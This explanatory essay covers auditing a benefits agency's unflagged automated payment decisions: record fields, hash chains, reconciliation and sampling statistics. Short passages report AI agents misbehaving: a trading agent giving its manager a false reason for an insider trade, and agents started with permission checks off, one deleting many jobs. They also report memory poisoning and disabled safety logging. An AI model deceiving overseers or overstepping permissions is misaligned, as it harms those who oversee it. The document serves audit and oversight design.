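The schema's three levels of detail also suit this kind of audit badly. They let busy systems keep full records only for high-stakes decisions and somewhat shorter ones for events that exceed a threshold. The lightest level omits the inputs, the score and the model version. An unflagged decision usually scored below the threshold, so it would get the lightest record, and a reviewer who drew it in a sample would have almost nothing to review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) mentions a similar approach, with full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. The system's own estimate of risk therefore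 determines which records are thin, but the audit is meant to test that estimate.

By default, the schema also replaces personal details with hashes, which are short codes computed from the original values. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a value has not changed, but cannot read the value from it. The agency could keep the hashes in the main log and the readable inputs in a separate store that few people can open.

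### One claim written out in full

Suppose the agency pays £900 a month, minus 50p for every £1 the claimant earned above £400 in the previous month. Its software paid one claimant £700 in March 2026 without raising a flag. The complete record might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | D-417733, monthly payment on an existing claim, 9 March 2026, 02:14 |
| Inputs as seen | February earnings £800; January earnings £780; bank details last changed 3 November 2024 |
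| Sources | Earnings from the tax authority's file of 8 March, 23:00; bank details from the claimant's online account at 02:14 |
| Payment rule | Version 7: £900 − 0.5 × (£800 − £400) = £700 |
| Model version | Payment-error model 4.2 |
| Score | 0.31 |
| Threshold in force | 0.80 |
| Flag rules that did not fire | Bank details changed within 14 days (version 2): no match. Earnings changed by over 25% (version 5): no match. Bank account shared with another claim (version 3): error, lookup timed out |
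| Outcome | No flag; £700 paid on 11 March |
| Later correction | 2 April, in a linked record: employer corrected February earnings to £1,000; payment due was £600 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.005; drawn for review on 31 March |

The claimant received £100 too much. An auditor can tell from the record that the software did its sum correctly but the tax authority's file contained the wrong figure. The right figure would have shown a 28% rise in earnings since January, and the 25% rule would have sent the claim to a caseworker. The auditor would also find that the software paid the claim even though the check for shared bank accounts never ran, a problem unrelated to the £100.

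If the agency had replaced £800 with £1,000 in its database, the auditor would have found a payment of £700 on earnings of £1,000 and blamed the payment rule.

### The same record without its threshold and model version

Now delete two lines from the record: the threshold and the model version.

| Audit question | With the full record | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Was the payment right? | No, it was £100 too high | Same answer |
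| How many decisions does this case represent? | About 200 | Same answer |
| Should the score have raised a flag under the settings in force? | No, 0.31 is below 0.80 | Unknown |
| Was the score just under the threshold? | No | Unknown |
| Would the model give this claim the same score again? | The auditor can run version 4.2 and see | Nobody can test it |
| Which other decisions did this version score? | A search for 4.2 finds them | Nobody can list them reliably |

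The agency could still estimate how many wrong payments it makes, but it would struggle to find out why it makes them. If the threshold that night was 0.80, the flagging software worked as designed. If someone had lowered it to 0.30, the software should have sent the claim to a caseworker but didn't. These faults need different repairs. The agency also couldn't do below-threshold testing, which means reviewing cases that scored just under the threshold.

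If a record omits the system's version, a separate history of the system's settings might fill the gap, but only if one version ran at a time. Many organisations try a new version on a small share of cases first, so the date alone does not identify the version. Leaving out the score would cause a similar problem. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a security filter whose threshold nobody could check afterwards, because the system had not logged the score it compared with that threshold.

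### What AI agents add

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses a series of steps and carries them out, often by calling other programs. Each call to another program is a tool call, and the values the agent sends with it are the call's arguments. PROV uses "agent" more broadly.

Suppose the agency uses an AI agent to handle changes in people's circumstances. If the agent requests January's earnings when it needs February's, it receives a genuine figure and may do every later step correctly. An auditor can find the mistake only if the record includes the arguments of the request as well as the reply. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the reply and the model's interpretation of it belong in separate fields. A lookup that returns nothing may mean that the claimant has no earnings or that the service was down. If the model writes "no earnings" in the reply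 field, a later reader will mistake the model's guess for the service's reply.

The record should also show exactly what a person approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint between the agent and its tools that can refer a proposed action to a person. The checkpoint records its decision on every proposal, including those that never go ahead, and stores the person's answer with the proposal. An auditor who finds a £900 payment can then see whether the caseworker approved £900, or approved £700 and the agent sent £900 instead.

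One AI agent may also hand part of a task to another. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, PROV's "acted on behalf of" relation can record this handoff, so an auditor can trace it from agent to agent back to the person who gave the original authority. But a task with dozens of calls and thousands of documents produces a large network of links, which can be slow to search.

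Some agents carry information from one session to the next, so the record must show what the agent stored and when it retrieved that information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical trading agent. The agent reads a doctored headline about the chipmaker Nvidia on Day 1, stores the conclusion that the company's outlook is good, and buys shares on Days 3 and 5. The Day 5 order looks unrelated to the headline unless the record includes the agent's memory.

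Ren and colleagues checked studies of trading agents for five things needed to reconstruct a decision: timed inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study recorded three of the five. Their coding is provisional and covers research papers, so trading firms may log more.

*Brain API* (2026) compares a detailed record with a plain log that contains one request and one verdict. All six audit questions could be answered from the detailed record, but only two from the log. The system's own designers chose the questions, so the score is weak evidence. The reason for the gap is more informative. Two of the four questions that could not be answered from the log concerned alternatives, and the log had no place for options that the system considered and rejected.

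### Storing an explanation or storing what a rerun needs

A model's explanation of its decision, such as "Low risk: earnings stable, bank details unchanged," may be untrue. Storing it would save the agency trouble, and it is easy to read and may help the agency meet a legal duty to give reasons. But Ren and colleagues conclude that an auditor should treat an explanation as a claim to test. They cite one study in which models classified financial data and gave explanations that did not match the inputs driving their answers, and another in which a trading agent gave its manager a false reason for an insider trade.

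Testing an explanation for a score requires the material to rerun the model. For the example claim, an auditor could replace February's £800 with £1,000 and run model 4.2 again. If the score stayed at 0.31, stable earnings were probably not the reason for it. Asking the model months later to explain the score would not replace this test, because its answer would be a rationale made up after the event, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes.

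With fixed rules or an ordinary scoring model, the same version and inputs should produce the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. If they don't, the record is wrong or incomplete. A matching rerun proves only that the system is consistent. For example, the software would pay this claimant £700 every time it read earnings of £800.

Language models are harder to rerun. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends storing the exact revision of the model, the prompt template, the software and hardware, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the raw output. Even then the output may differ, because an exact repeat can also require the state of the random-number generator, the contents of temporary memory and a trace of the other requests that the computer processed in the same batch. If a supplier hosts the model, it may also replace the version without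 telling the agency, which then can't rerun the version that made the decision.

Ren and colleagues found in a test that the most advanced models were between 50% and 96% repeatable on identical inputs. Some small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, so an agency that chose a model for its consistency might get one that was usually wrong.

With variation on this scale, a rerun that gives a different result does not by itself show that the record is faulty. If the agency sampled 4,900 unflagged decisions a year and its model gave the same result on a rerun 96% of the time, about 196 of them would come out differently on a single rerun even if every record were perfect. An auditor should therefore run a disputed case several times. If the claim goes unflagged in 19 runs out of 20, the original result was typical. If it goes unflagged in only 11, the original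 result was close to a coin toss, which is itself a finding that no stored explanation would have revealed. The reviewer should still judge the original output, since that was the one that affected the claimant.

### Whether a complete record is good enough

A record can have every field and still be useless. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and a reader can use it, with the items it cites, in four ways: to explain the outcome, to see the limits of what it establishes, to work out the decision again, and to challenge it. Where a decision cannot be repeated, the record may say so and explain why. From these uses Brandes derives ten questions:

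1. What did someone assert, and who was it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What was the outcome, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the outcome not establish?
8. What must remain true for it to hold?
9. Can someone work out the decision again, and which parts can't they repeat?
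10. Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it?

Brandes justifies each question by removing its answer and checking which use fails, as with the deleted threshold above. The example claim has no answer to questions 7 and 10. The missing answer to question 7 could do harm, because a caseworker who sees a long run of unflagged payments may assume someone once checked the claim.

Brandes designed the questions for matters that need some judgement, and considers an ordinary event log enough where everything was already settled. A payment calculated from a fixed formula may not need the questions. The decision not to flag that payment is a better candidate for them, because it depends on a threshold that somebody chose.

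Brandes then tested how much a computer can check. Brandes made 164 variants of three invented records, each variant with a single defect. The original records were about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change to a clinical-trial registry. Schema validation, the usual automatic check that a record has the right parts in the right format, rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or internal contradictions. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty.

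Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects, so the result does not predict how well the checks would work on real records. Two other invented records passed every check. One accurately described a decision that misapplied its own rule, a mistake that a careful reader could find by applying the rule to the evidence listed. In the other, Brandes had rewritten a dissenting vote as agreement, which an investigator could detect only by comparing the record with a log that the decision-maker did not write.

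The only real records Brandes examined were 25 statements of reasons from 25 online platforms, taken from the EU's public database of content restrictions. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. The database has no fields for questions 2, 8, 9 and 10, and only two statements addressed any of these in free text. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted copying the date of its decision into the field for the date of the content so that the upload would work.

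A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the work. The sample is far too small to establish how common empty statements are in a database of more than 4.7 billion, and all but two of the sampled statements came from a single day. The versions sent to users may also contain more detail, because the law requires them to explain how to appeal.

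Making a field compulsory does not ensure that people fill it in properly. Before relying on its records, the agency could ask a caseworker who has never used the system to recalculate twenty payments, each from its record alone.

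## Making sure no decision goes unrecorded

The agency will draw its random sample from stored records, so it matters which ones are missing. A few records missing at random would have little effect on an estimate. But systems tend to lose records during database crashes and overload, when a fraud check is also more likely to time out and let a claim through.

Engineers distinguish a log's integrity from its completeness. A log has integrity if nobody has altered or deleted its records unnoticed, and it is complete if every decision has a record. The best-known tools for protecting logs deal with integrity, so a log can pass all their checks even if some decisions were never recorded.

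### What a hash chain can detect

A hash, the short code that a program computes from a text, is always the same for the same text and completely different if a single character changes. A hash chain uses these codes to tie each record to the one before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for a chain built with the common hash function SHA-256:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

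Here eᵢ is the record in position i, written in a standard format so that equal records give equal text. The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end, and hᵢ is the resulting hash. The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀. With three payment decisions it works like this:

1. The software joins h₀ to the first record, "D-1, £700", and computes h₁.
2. It joins h₁ to "D-2, £540" and computes h₂.
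3. It joins h₂ to "D-3, £910" and computes h₃.

To verify the chain, an auditor recomputes every hash from the records and compares the results with the stored hashes. If someone has changed the first payment to £600, the recomputed h₁ won't match. Replacing the stored h₁ as well would only move the mismatch to h₂. Deleting D-2 also breaks the chain, because h₃ depends on h₂.

Suppose a crash destroys D-3 and its hash. The auditor recomputes h₁ and h₂, and both match. Nothing in the first two records depends on the third, so the auditor sees a valid chain of two decisions. Numbering the records doesn't help, because the sequence 1, 2 has no gap. When the software restarts, it gives the next decision the number 3 and attaches it to h₂. The chain stays valid, and nobody can tell from it that a £910 payment is missing.

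### Checkpoints held by an outside party

The agency could send its external auditor a checkpoint every night, containing the number of records so far and the latest hash. If the auditor holds a checkpoint for 2,740 records and the agency later produces a chain of 2,733, seven records are missing. A checkpoint also protects against an insider who changes an old record and recomputes every hash after it. The new chain would verify, but its hash at position 2,740 would differ from the auditor's copy. The auditor can make both comparisons without seeing any claimant's details.

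Many systems use a Merkle tree to compute a checkpoint for a batch of records. The software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash remains. To prove later that a record belonged to a batch of 100, the agency has to produce only that record and about seven hashes, instead of the whole batch.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares places to keep checkpoints. It considers a hash chain enough for internal audit if the chain is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a public transparency log may be the cheapest choice. The paper recommends a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on any neutral party. Publishing a checkpoint there for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events,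 which would come to about $23 a year for the agency's million decisions. That is affordable, but a public agency with an official auditor probably doesn't need a blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design, because the recorder protects only the events that reach it. A checkpoint also covers only records that existed when someone made it. In the chains that Shaw exported, up to several hundred of the newest events had no checkpoint yet. If a crash had destroyed those events, the outside party would have had nothing to compare. More frequent checkpoints shorten the time that new events go without one but can't eliminate it.

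### Storing the record before giving the answer

Shaw's system, Oathpost, decides whether an AI agent may make a tool call. Before answering, it adds the decision to a hash chain in a database and waits for confirmation that the record is on disk. If it can't store the record, it returns an error instead of a decision. Under the same rule, the benefits agency would send no payment instruction until the record of the decision was on disk.

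Many systems answer first and write the record afterwards, which is faster but can lose records. Shaw cites the builders of a gateway for language models, who reported that their first queue for writing records this way silently lost data in production. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for applying rules, holds its decision log in memory and drops the oldest entries when space runs out, which is most likely when the system is busiest. An agency with such a log might lose the records an auditor would most want, such as those from the night it first applied a new rule to every claim.

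Shaw tested Oathpost in 70 runs, sending it about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds in each run, or 155,946 requests in total. Five runs had no fault. In the others, Shaw introduced a fault after 20 seconds and repaired it after 40, testing each of 13 kinds of fault five times. These included crashing the database, cutting the network, filling the disk and killing the decision program. The clients kept a list of the answers they received, and after each run a separate checker compared that list with the chain.

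The clients received 125,112 decisions, and the chain held exactly one record of each. Shaw then repeated the database crash with a weaker setting that lets the database confirm a record before writing it to disk. Over five runs, the records of seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, at least one in each run, but all five chains still verified.

Those seven losses show that the checker can detect a loss, which makes the zero in the main experiment much more meaningful. The zero still does not guarantee that the system never loses a record, because most of the danger lies in the fraction of a second around a crash, and Shaw caused most kinds of fault only five times. Shaw also built both the system and the checker, and did not test a power failure or an operator who deletes records on purpose.

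The rule limits speed. In five repetitions on one laptop, the system managed a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while answering 99% of requests within half a second. Each customer's records must join a single chain one at a time, and each record occupies the chain for about 13 milliseconds. Writing to disk took only about 2.5 milliseconds. Messages to and from the database took much of the rest, so Shaw estimates that a database 3 milliseconds further away would roughly halve the limit. Customers with separate chains do not delay each other.

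At 58.5 decisions a second, the agency could process its roughly 83,000 monthly decisions in about 24 minutes. A card network that approves thousands of payments a second would have to divide its records among many chains.

The refusals matter more to the agency than the speed. Under most of the faults Shaw tested, between a fifth and a quarter of requests got an error instead of a decision. A benefits payment can usually wait until morning, but if the payment is a week late, the claimant may not be able to pay the rent. Oathpost has a second mode for actions that can't wait. The client goes ahead without a decision and writes a note of this, called a gap marker, to its own disk. Shaw tested this mode under three of the faults, and every action that went ahead left a decision record or a gap marker. In 65 cases it left both, so an auditor who added the two totals would count those actions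 twice.

### A recorded decision may not have been carried out

Shaw's chains contained decisions that no client acted on. In 287 cases the chain held a decision but the client had received no answer, and in one case the client had received a refusal. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of those delivered, arrived after the two seconds that Oathpost's client software normally waits. A client set to refuse in such cases would have stopped the action even though the chain recorded "allow".

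Better programming can't remove this mismatch entirely, because a program can always fail after it stores the record and before its answer arrives. If it answered first, a failure between the two steps would leave an action with no record, which is harder for an auditor to discover.

The agency's decision log can't serve as its list of payments, because a payment can fail after the agency decides to make it. If an auditor read every "pay £700" as £700 paid, the estimate of overpayments would include money that never left the agency. The same mistake would be worse for claimants, because someone whose payment failed would appear to have been paid. The agency should record each payment from the bank's confirmation and link that record to the decision.

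### Why an auditor needs an independent record

Shaw's checker found the seven lost decisions because the clients had kept their own list of answers. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an auditor who wants to rule out omissions needs some evidence of this kind. In the proof, an AI agent and the team that runs it write and sign their own log. They may leave things out but never invent an entry. The team says that every email the agent sent had a valid permission. Consider two possible histories:

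- The agent sends emails a and b, both with permission.
- The agent sends a and b with permission and c without it, and c never enters the log.

The log is the same in both histories, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "True" would be wrong in the second history and "false" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is that the question can't be settled from the log. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the log held by an outside party don't change this, because c was never among the entries they protect. The argument also applies to an honest team whose software crashed before it recorded c.

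One email with no matching permission disproves the team's statement, provided that the list of permissions is complete. Supporting the statement takes much more evidence. The auditor needs a source that would reveal any email sent without permission, such as the log of a mail gateway that another team runs and that every outgoing email must pass through.

Zhao illustrates the comparison with a gateway log of four emails and a signed agent log of three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The mismatch alone doesn't show which happened, but the auditor has a particular email to investigate. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected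 none, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

An independent record has to cover every route. If some emails could leave without passing through the gateway, an email could be missing from both logs even if they matched perfectly.

### Matching payments against decisions

The benefits agency's bank statement is a good independent record. The agency can match each payment to a decision by the decision number, the amount and the recipient. A comparison for March might look like this.

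| | Number |
|---|---|
| Decisions to pay in the agency's log | 80,140 |
| Payments on the bank statement | 80,128 |
| Decisions matched to a payment | 80,050 |
| Decisions with no matching payment | 90 |
| Payments with no matching decision | 78 |

The March log has no matching decision for 78 payments, and 90 decisions have no matching payment. Because these mismatches largely offset each other, there are only 12 more decisions than payments. A manager who compared only the totals might conclude that every payment had a record and that 12 payments were still to be made.

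Most of the mismatches have ordinary explanations. Of the 90 decisions, the agency made 61 at the end of March, and the bank paid them in April. The bank rejected the other 29 because the accounts had closed, so someone needs to call those claimants. Of the 78 payments, 44 belong to decisions in the February log, and caseworkers made seven by hand. Nobody can find a decision for the remaining 27.

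The agency can learn more from the times of those 27 payments than from their share of the month's payments, which is about 0.03%. If all 27 left the agency within one minute of a database crash, the crash probably erased the end of the agency's chain, and the next crash will do the same. If they are spread over the month and went to a few bank accounts, someone may be paying money outside the system. The agency should review all 27, because a random sample of the log could never include them. It can use the earnings files to recalculate what each person was due, but it may not be able to recover the scores.

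The comparison must use the bank's own statement rather than the agency's copy of the payment file it sent to the bank. If the agency's software creates that file and the decision log from the same database table, a lost row could be missing from both.

The agency can't find unrecorded refusals from a bank statement, because a refused claim produces no payment. It needs a list that its decision software doesn't write, such as the front desk's register of new claims. Suppose the register has 6,200 claims for March, of which 5,900 have a decision record and 288 are still open. The other 12 have neither, and the people who made them may never get an answer. For existing claims, the agency can list everyone the bank paid in February but not in March. Each of them should have a record that explains why the payment stopped.

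### When recording depends on the flag

Logging systems can also discard unflagged decisions by design. Software engineers follow a request through several programs with a trace, a timed record of each step. A busy service produces more traces than its owner wants to store, so engineers often use tail-based sampling, in which the monitoring software decides whether to keep a trace after the request has finished. It typically keeps every trace that contains an error or an unusual delay, plus a small random share of the rest. This works well for engineers, who mostly want to know why something broke.

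If the agency set its software to keep flagged decisions and 1% of the others, it would have all 20,000 flagged records and about 9,800 of the 980,000 unflagged ones. An auditor could still estimate the miss rate from the 9,800 if the software picked them at random. But if the auditor then found a fault, the agency could identify only about one in a hundred of the claimants affected. Without the random 1%, it would have no records of unflagged decisions except those that were slow or produced an error. The agency can continue sampling its traces as long as it stores every decision record separately.

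A single setting can have a similar effect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed one such case in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, this protection was off on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

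The Next Web writes that the classifiers did not run on this traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a setting that disabled the classifiers and the logging of their flags, so it is unclear whether the classifiers raised flags that nobody stored or raised none. In both cases the list of flags would have been empty, as it would have been if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

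Anthropic could search the raw transcripts afterwards because they had survived. If the same setting had controlled the transcripts, there would have been nothing to search. The company might have found the gap much sooner by storing a classifier result for every exchange, including "no match". Anyone who compared the number of exchanges with the number of results on the first day would have found many exchanges and no results.

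ai.rud.is recounts another incident from the same report, in which Anthropic did not log one employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out about the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record with which to confirm this.

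### Writing the record first

The agency can avoid these failures by writing a record before the flag exists, with a program that the flag's settings do not control. For each claim, the order would be:

1. When a payment falls due, a recording program gives the decision a number and stores the inputs.
2. The flagging software reads those stored inputs, so that the record and the score rest on the same figures. It adds its result in a linked record, whether or not it raises a flag.
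3. The payment program checks that both records are on disk before it sends an instruction to the bank.
4. The bank's confirmation, or its rejection, goes into another linked record.

An auditor can tell where a decision stopped by checking which records are missing. If a claim has stored inputs but no result, the flagging software failed or someone switched it off. If it has a result but no record from the bank, the payment may not have gone out.

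The agency should number decisions using a counter kept outside the database that stores the records. Shaw's weakened system stored the position in the chain in the same database as the decisions, so the crash erased both and the numbering resumed without a gap. With a separate counter, the next decision would have received a later number, and the gap would have shown how many decisions were missing.

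The agency can test this arrangement before relying on it. On a test copy of the system, it could switch off the flag and run 1,000 claims, which should produce 1,000 sets of stored inputs, no results and no payments. It could then delete ten decisions from a copy of the March log and give that copy to the staff who do the monthly matching, without telling them which decisions it deleted. If they can't name all ten, the agency can't rely on their work in months when they find nothing missing.

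## Drawing a sample of unflagged decisions

Once every decision has a record, the agency can choose some of the 980,000 unflagged decisions for review. It has to choose them at random, because if staff pick the cases that look interesting, nobody can tell how many other cases each one represents. The agency fixes each decision's chance of selection, called its inclusion probability, in advance and uses these probabilities to scale its findings up to all 980,000 decisions. How it should set them depends on the question it wants to answer.

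| Design | How it works | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every unflagged decision has the same chance | How many misses are there in total? |
| Stratified | Separate random samples come from groups defined in advance | How many misses are there, and in which groups? |
| Below-threshold | The sample covers only scores just under the threshold | Would a lower threshold find enough errors to justify the work? |
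| Risk-weighted | Decisions that look riskier have a higher chance | How common is a rare kind of error? |
| Sequential | Reviewers stop when the results meet a rule set in advance | Is the miss rate below a given limit? |
| Random release | A few flagged cases go ahead as if unflagged | How many flagged cases were harmless? |

### A simple random sample

Suppose the agency draws 1,500 unflagged decisions at random and reviewers find 15 misses. Applying that 1% rate to all 980,000 unflagged decisions gives an estimate of 9,800 misses. The agency can use this estimate to fill in the table that it could not complete from the flagged cases alone.

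| | Decision wrong | Decision right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then reviewed | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Unflagged (estimated) | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| All decisions | 17,800 | 982,200 | 1,000,000 |

Estimated recall is 8,000 divided by 17,800, or about 45%.

Another random sample of 1,500 decisions might have contained 10 misses or 21, so the agency should report a 95% interval with the estimate. In the usual exact method, the lower limit is the miss rate at which a sample would contain 15 or more misses only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would contain 15 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Here the limits are 0.56% and 1.64%, or about 5,500 and 16,100 misses, which puts recall between 33% and 59%. That range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that the flag catches 90% of errors.

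A larger sample narrows the range slowly. At the example claim's inclusion probability of 0.005, the agency would review about 4,900 decisions a year. If 49 of those were misses, the estimate would still be 9,800, with an interval from about 7,300 to 12,900. Roughly halving the range would therefore take more than three times as many reviews. The total number of unflagged decisions hardly affects the precision. If there were only 98,000, the agency could estimate the miss rate about as well from 1,500 reviews.

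Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, criticise a common belief among lawyers that a sample of about 2,400 makes any estimate accurate to within 2%. The margin is two percentage points of the whole population, which for the agency would be 19,600 decisions, twice its estimate of the misses. When the thing being counted is rare, the margin depends on how many cases the reviewers find, so nobody can guarantee it before the review.

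### When reviewers find no misses

If reviewers check 300 decisions and find no misses, a manager may want to report that there are none. But if a share p of unflagged decisions are misses, the chance that n random ones are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the clean sample leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 reviews find no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%, or 9,800 misses. A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with the 45% recall that the agency estimated from its 15 misses.

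The same equation gives the number of reviews needed to find at least one miss with probability c:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Miss rate | Misses among 980,000 | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,800 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 980 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 29,956 |

A sample of this size can show that misses exist, but it is too small to estimate their number precisely. If reviewers found one miss in 299 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of misses would run from about 80 to about 18,000.

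### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers already sample unflagged items in this way. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests. With hundreds of thousands of emails to search, lawyers use keywords or a trained model to select some for review and set the rest aside. They then run an elusion test by checking a random sample of the documents set aside. The elusion rate, their name for the miss rate, is the share of the set-aside documents that are relevant. In *City of Rockford* (2018), a federal court required the test after a keyword search, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*.

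In July 2023, Favro, a court-appointed special master in a patent case, ruled on one such test in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Deal Genius had redone some of its email searches and given 54 documents to its opponent, O2COOL. It then reviewed 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had set aside and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. By the time of the ruling, the set-aside documents numbered 662,502, and Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. That estimate is very rough because it rests on only two relevant documents. For the original 590,706, the 95% interval runs from about 60 relevant documents to 1,800.

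Favro mentions that parties may agree to stop searching if the elusion rate is below a benchmark such as 2%. In this case, a search could have met a 2% benchmark and still missed almost 12,000 documents.

O2COOL then proposed a new search term, which found 28 more relevant documents. None of them had been in the sample, and Favro took this as a reason to doubt the test. It was a weak reason, because the sample included only one in every 246 documents and so had an 89% chance of missing all 28. A random sample can indicate how much is missing, but a targeted search is a better way to find it. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

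A low elusion rate does not imply high recall. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give the example of software that selects 100,000 of a million documents. Of the selected documents, 55,000 are relevant, but so are 45,000 of the 900,000 set aside. The elusion rate is only 5%, but recall is 55%.

The elusion test also can't detect relevant documents that a human reviewer wrongly rejected, because those are no longer in the pile it samples. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave of 45,004 documents. A 24-person team's elusion test implied recall of 100%, but when an expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, recall was 64%. That sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the 64% could be wrong by about 11 points either way. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article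 from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, lists five comparisons from an earlier study. The elusion test alone overstated recall in all five, by 16 to 36 points.

According to an ACEDS article, courts in the Uber and insulin-pricing litigation have since rejected plans that relied on an elusion sample alone. Its author has advised plaintiffs in both cases.

Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling all three groups of documents: 400 of those selected for handing over, 400 of those that reviewers rejected and 1,600 of those the software set aside. If the 1,600 contain nothing relevant, they put the upper limit on the share of relevant documents in the set-aside group at 0.23%. (This is a little above 3/n because they calculate a two-sided interval.) The same result at the benefits agency would mean at most about 2,260 misses and recall of at least 78%. The agency should also sample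 some of the 12,000 flagged decisions that caseworkers judged to be right, in case caseworkers made mistakes.

### Dividing the decisions into groups

When inclusion probabilities differ, the agency has to weight its findings. It can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two American statisticians published in 1952:

T̂ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum is over the sampled decisions, where yᵢ is 1 if decision i is a miss and 0 otherwise, πᵢ is its inclusion probability, and T̂ is the estimated number of misses. In the simple random sample, every πᵢ was 1,500/980,000, so each miss counted as about 653 and the 15 misses gave an estimate of 9,800. Akhtyamov's updating program left out this step.

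The estimator is right on average over repeated samples as long as every decision has some chance of being selected. The estimate doesn't cover decisions that couldn't be selected.

Suppose that 80,000 of the unflagged decisions scored just below the threshold and 6% of them are wrong, compared with 0.6% of the other 900,000. The first group then contains 4,800 errors and the second 5,400, for a total of 10,200. Because errors are ten times as common near the threshold, a manager might assign 1,000 of the 1,500 reviews to that group.

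The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth. For separate random samples from each group, or stratum, it is:

SE = √( Σ Nₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

Here Nₕ is the number of decisions in stratum h, pₕ its miss rate and nₕ the number reviewed. The manager's plan gives:

- Near the threshold: 80,000² × 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 ≈ 361,000
- Everything else: 900,000² × 0.006 × 0.994 / 500 ≈ 9,662,000

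The square root of the sum is about 3,170. The manager would have done better to ignore the scores altogether.

| Plan | Reviews near the threshold | Other reviews | Misses found, on average | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's plan | 1,000 | 500 | 63 | 3,170 | ±6,200 |
| Simple random sample | about 122 | about 1,378 | 16 | 2,570 | ±5,000 |
| Best split | about 320 | about 1,180 | 26 | 2,290 | ±4,500 |

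The manager's plan finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate of their total number. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 900,000 decisions. Reviewers can expect to find only three misses there, and each counts as 1,800 in the estimate. If they happen to find five, the estimate rises by 3,600.

The best split makes the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to Nₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), so large strata get many reviews even if errors there are uncommon. A simple random sample would need about 1,900 reviews to be as precise. The agency doesn't know the miss rates before it starts, but it can estimate them from last year's results or a small pilot. If it has neither, it can split the reviews in proportion to stratum size, which gives a standard error of about 2,540 in this example.

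Each stratum needs enough reviews to support a conclusion about it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which studies revisions that suppress alerts in security software, estimates a detector's recall partly by reviewing 15 revisions from each of four groups that the detector had not picked out. Even if all 15 in a group were correctly left out, the group's miss rate could be as high as 18%.

### What below-threshold testing can settle

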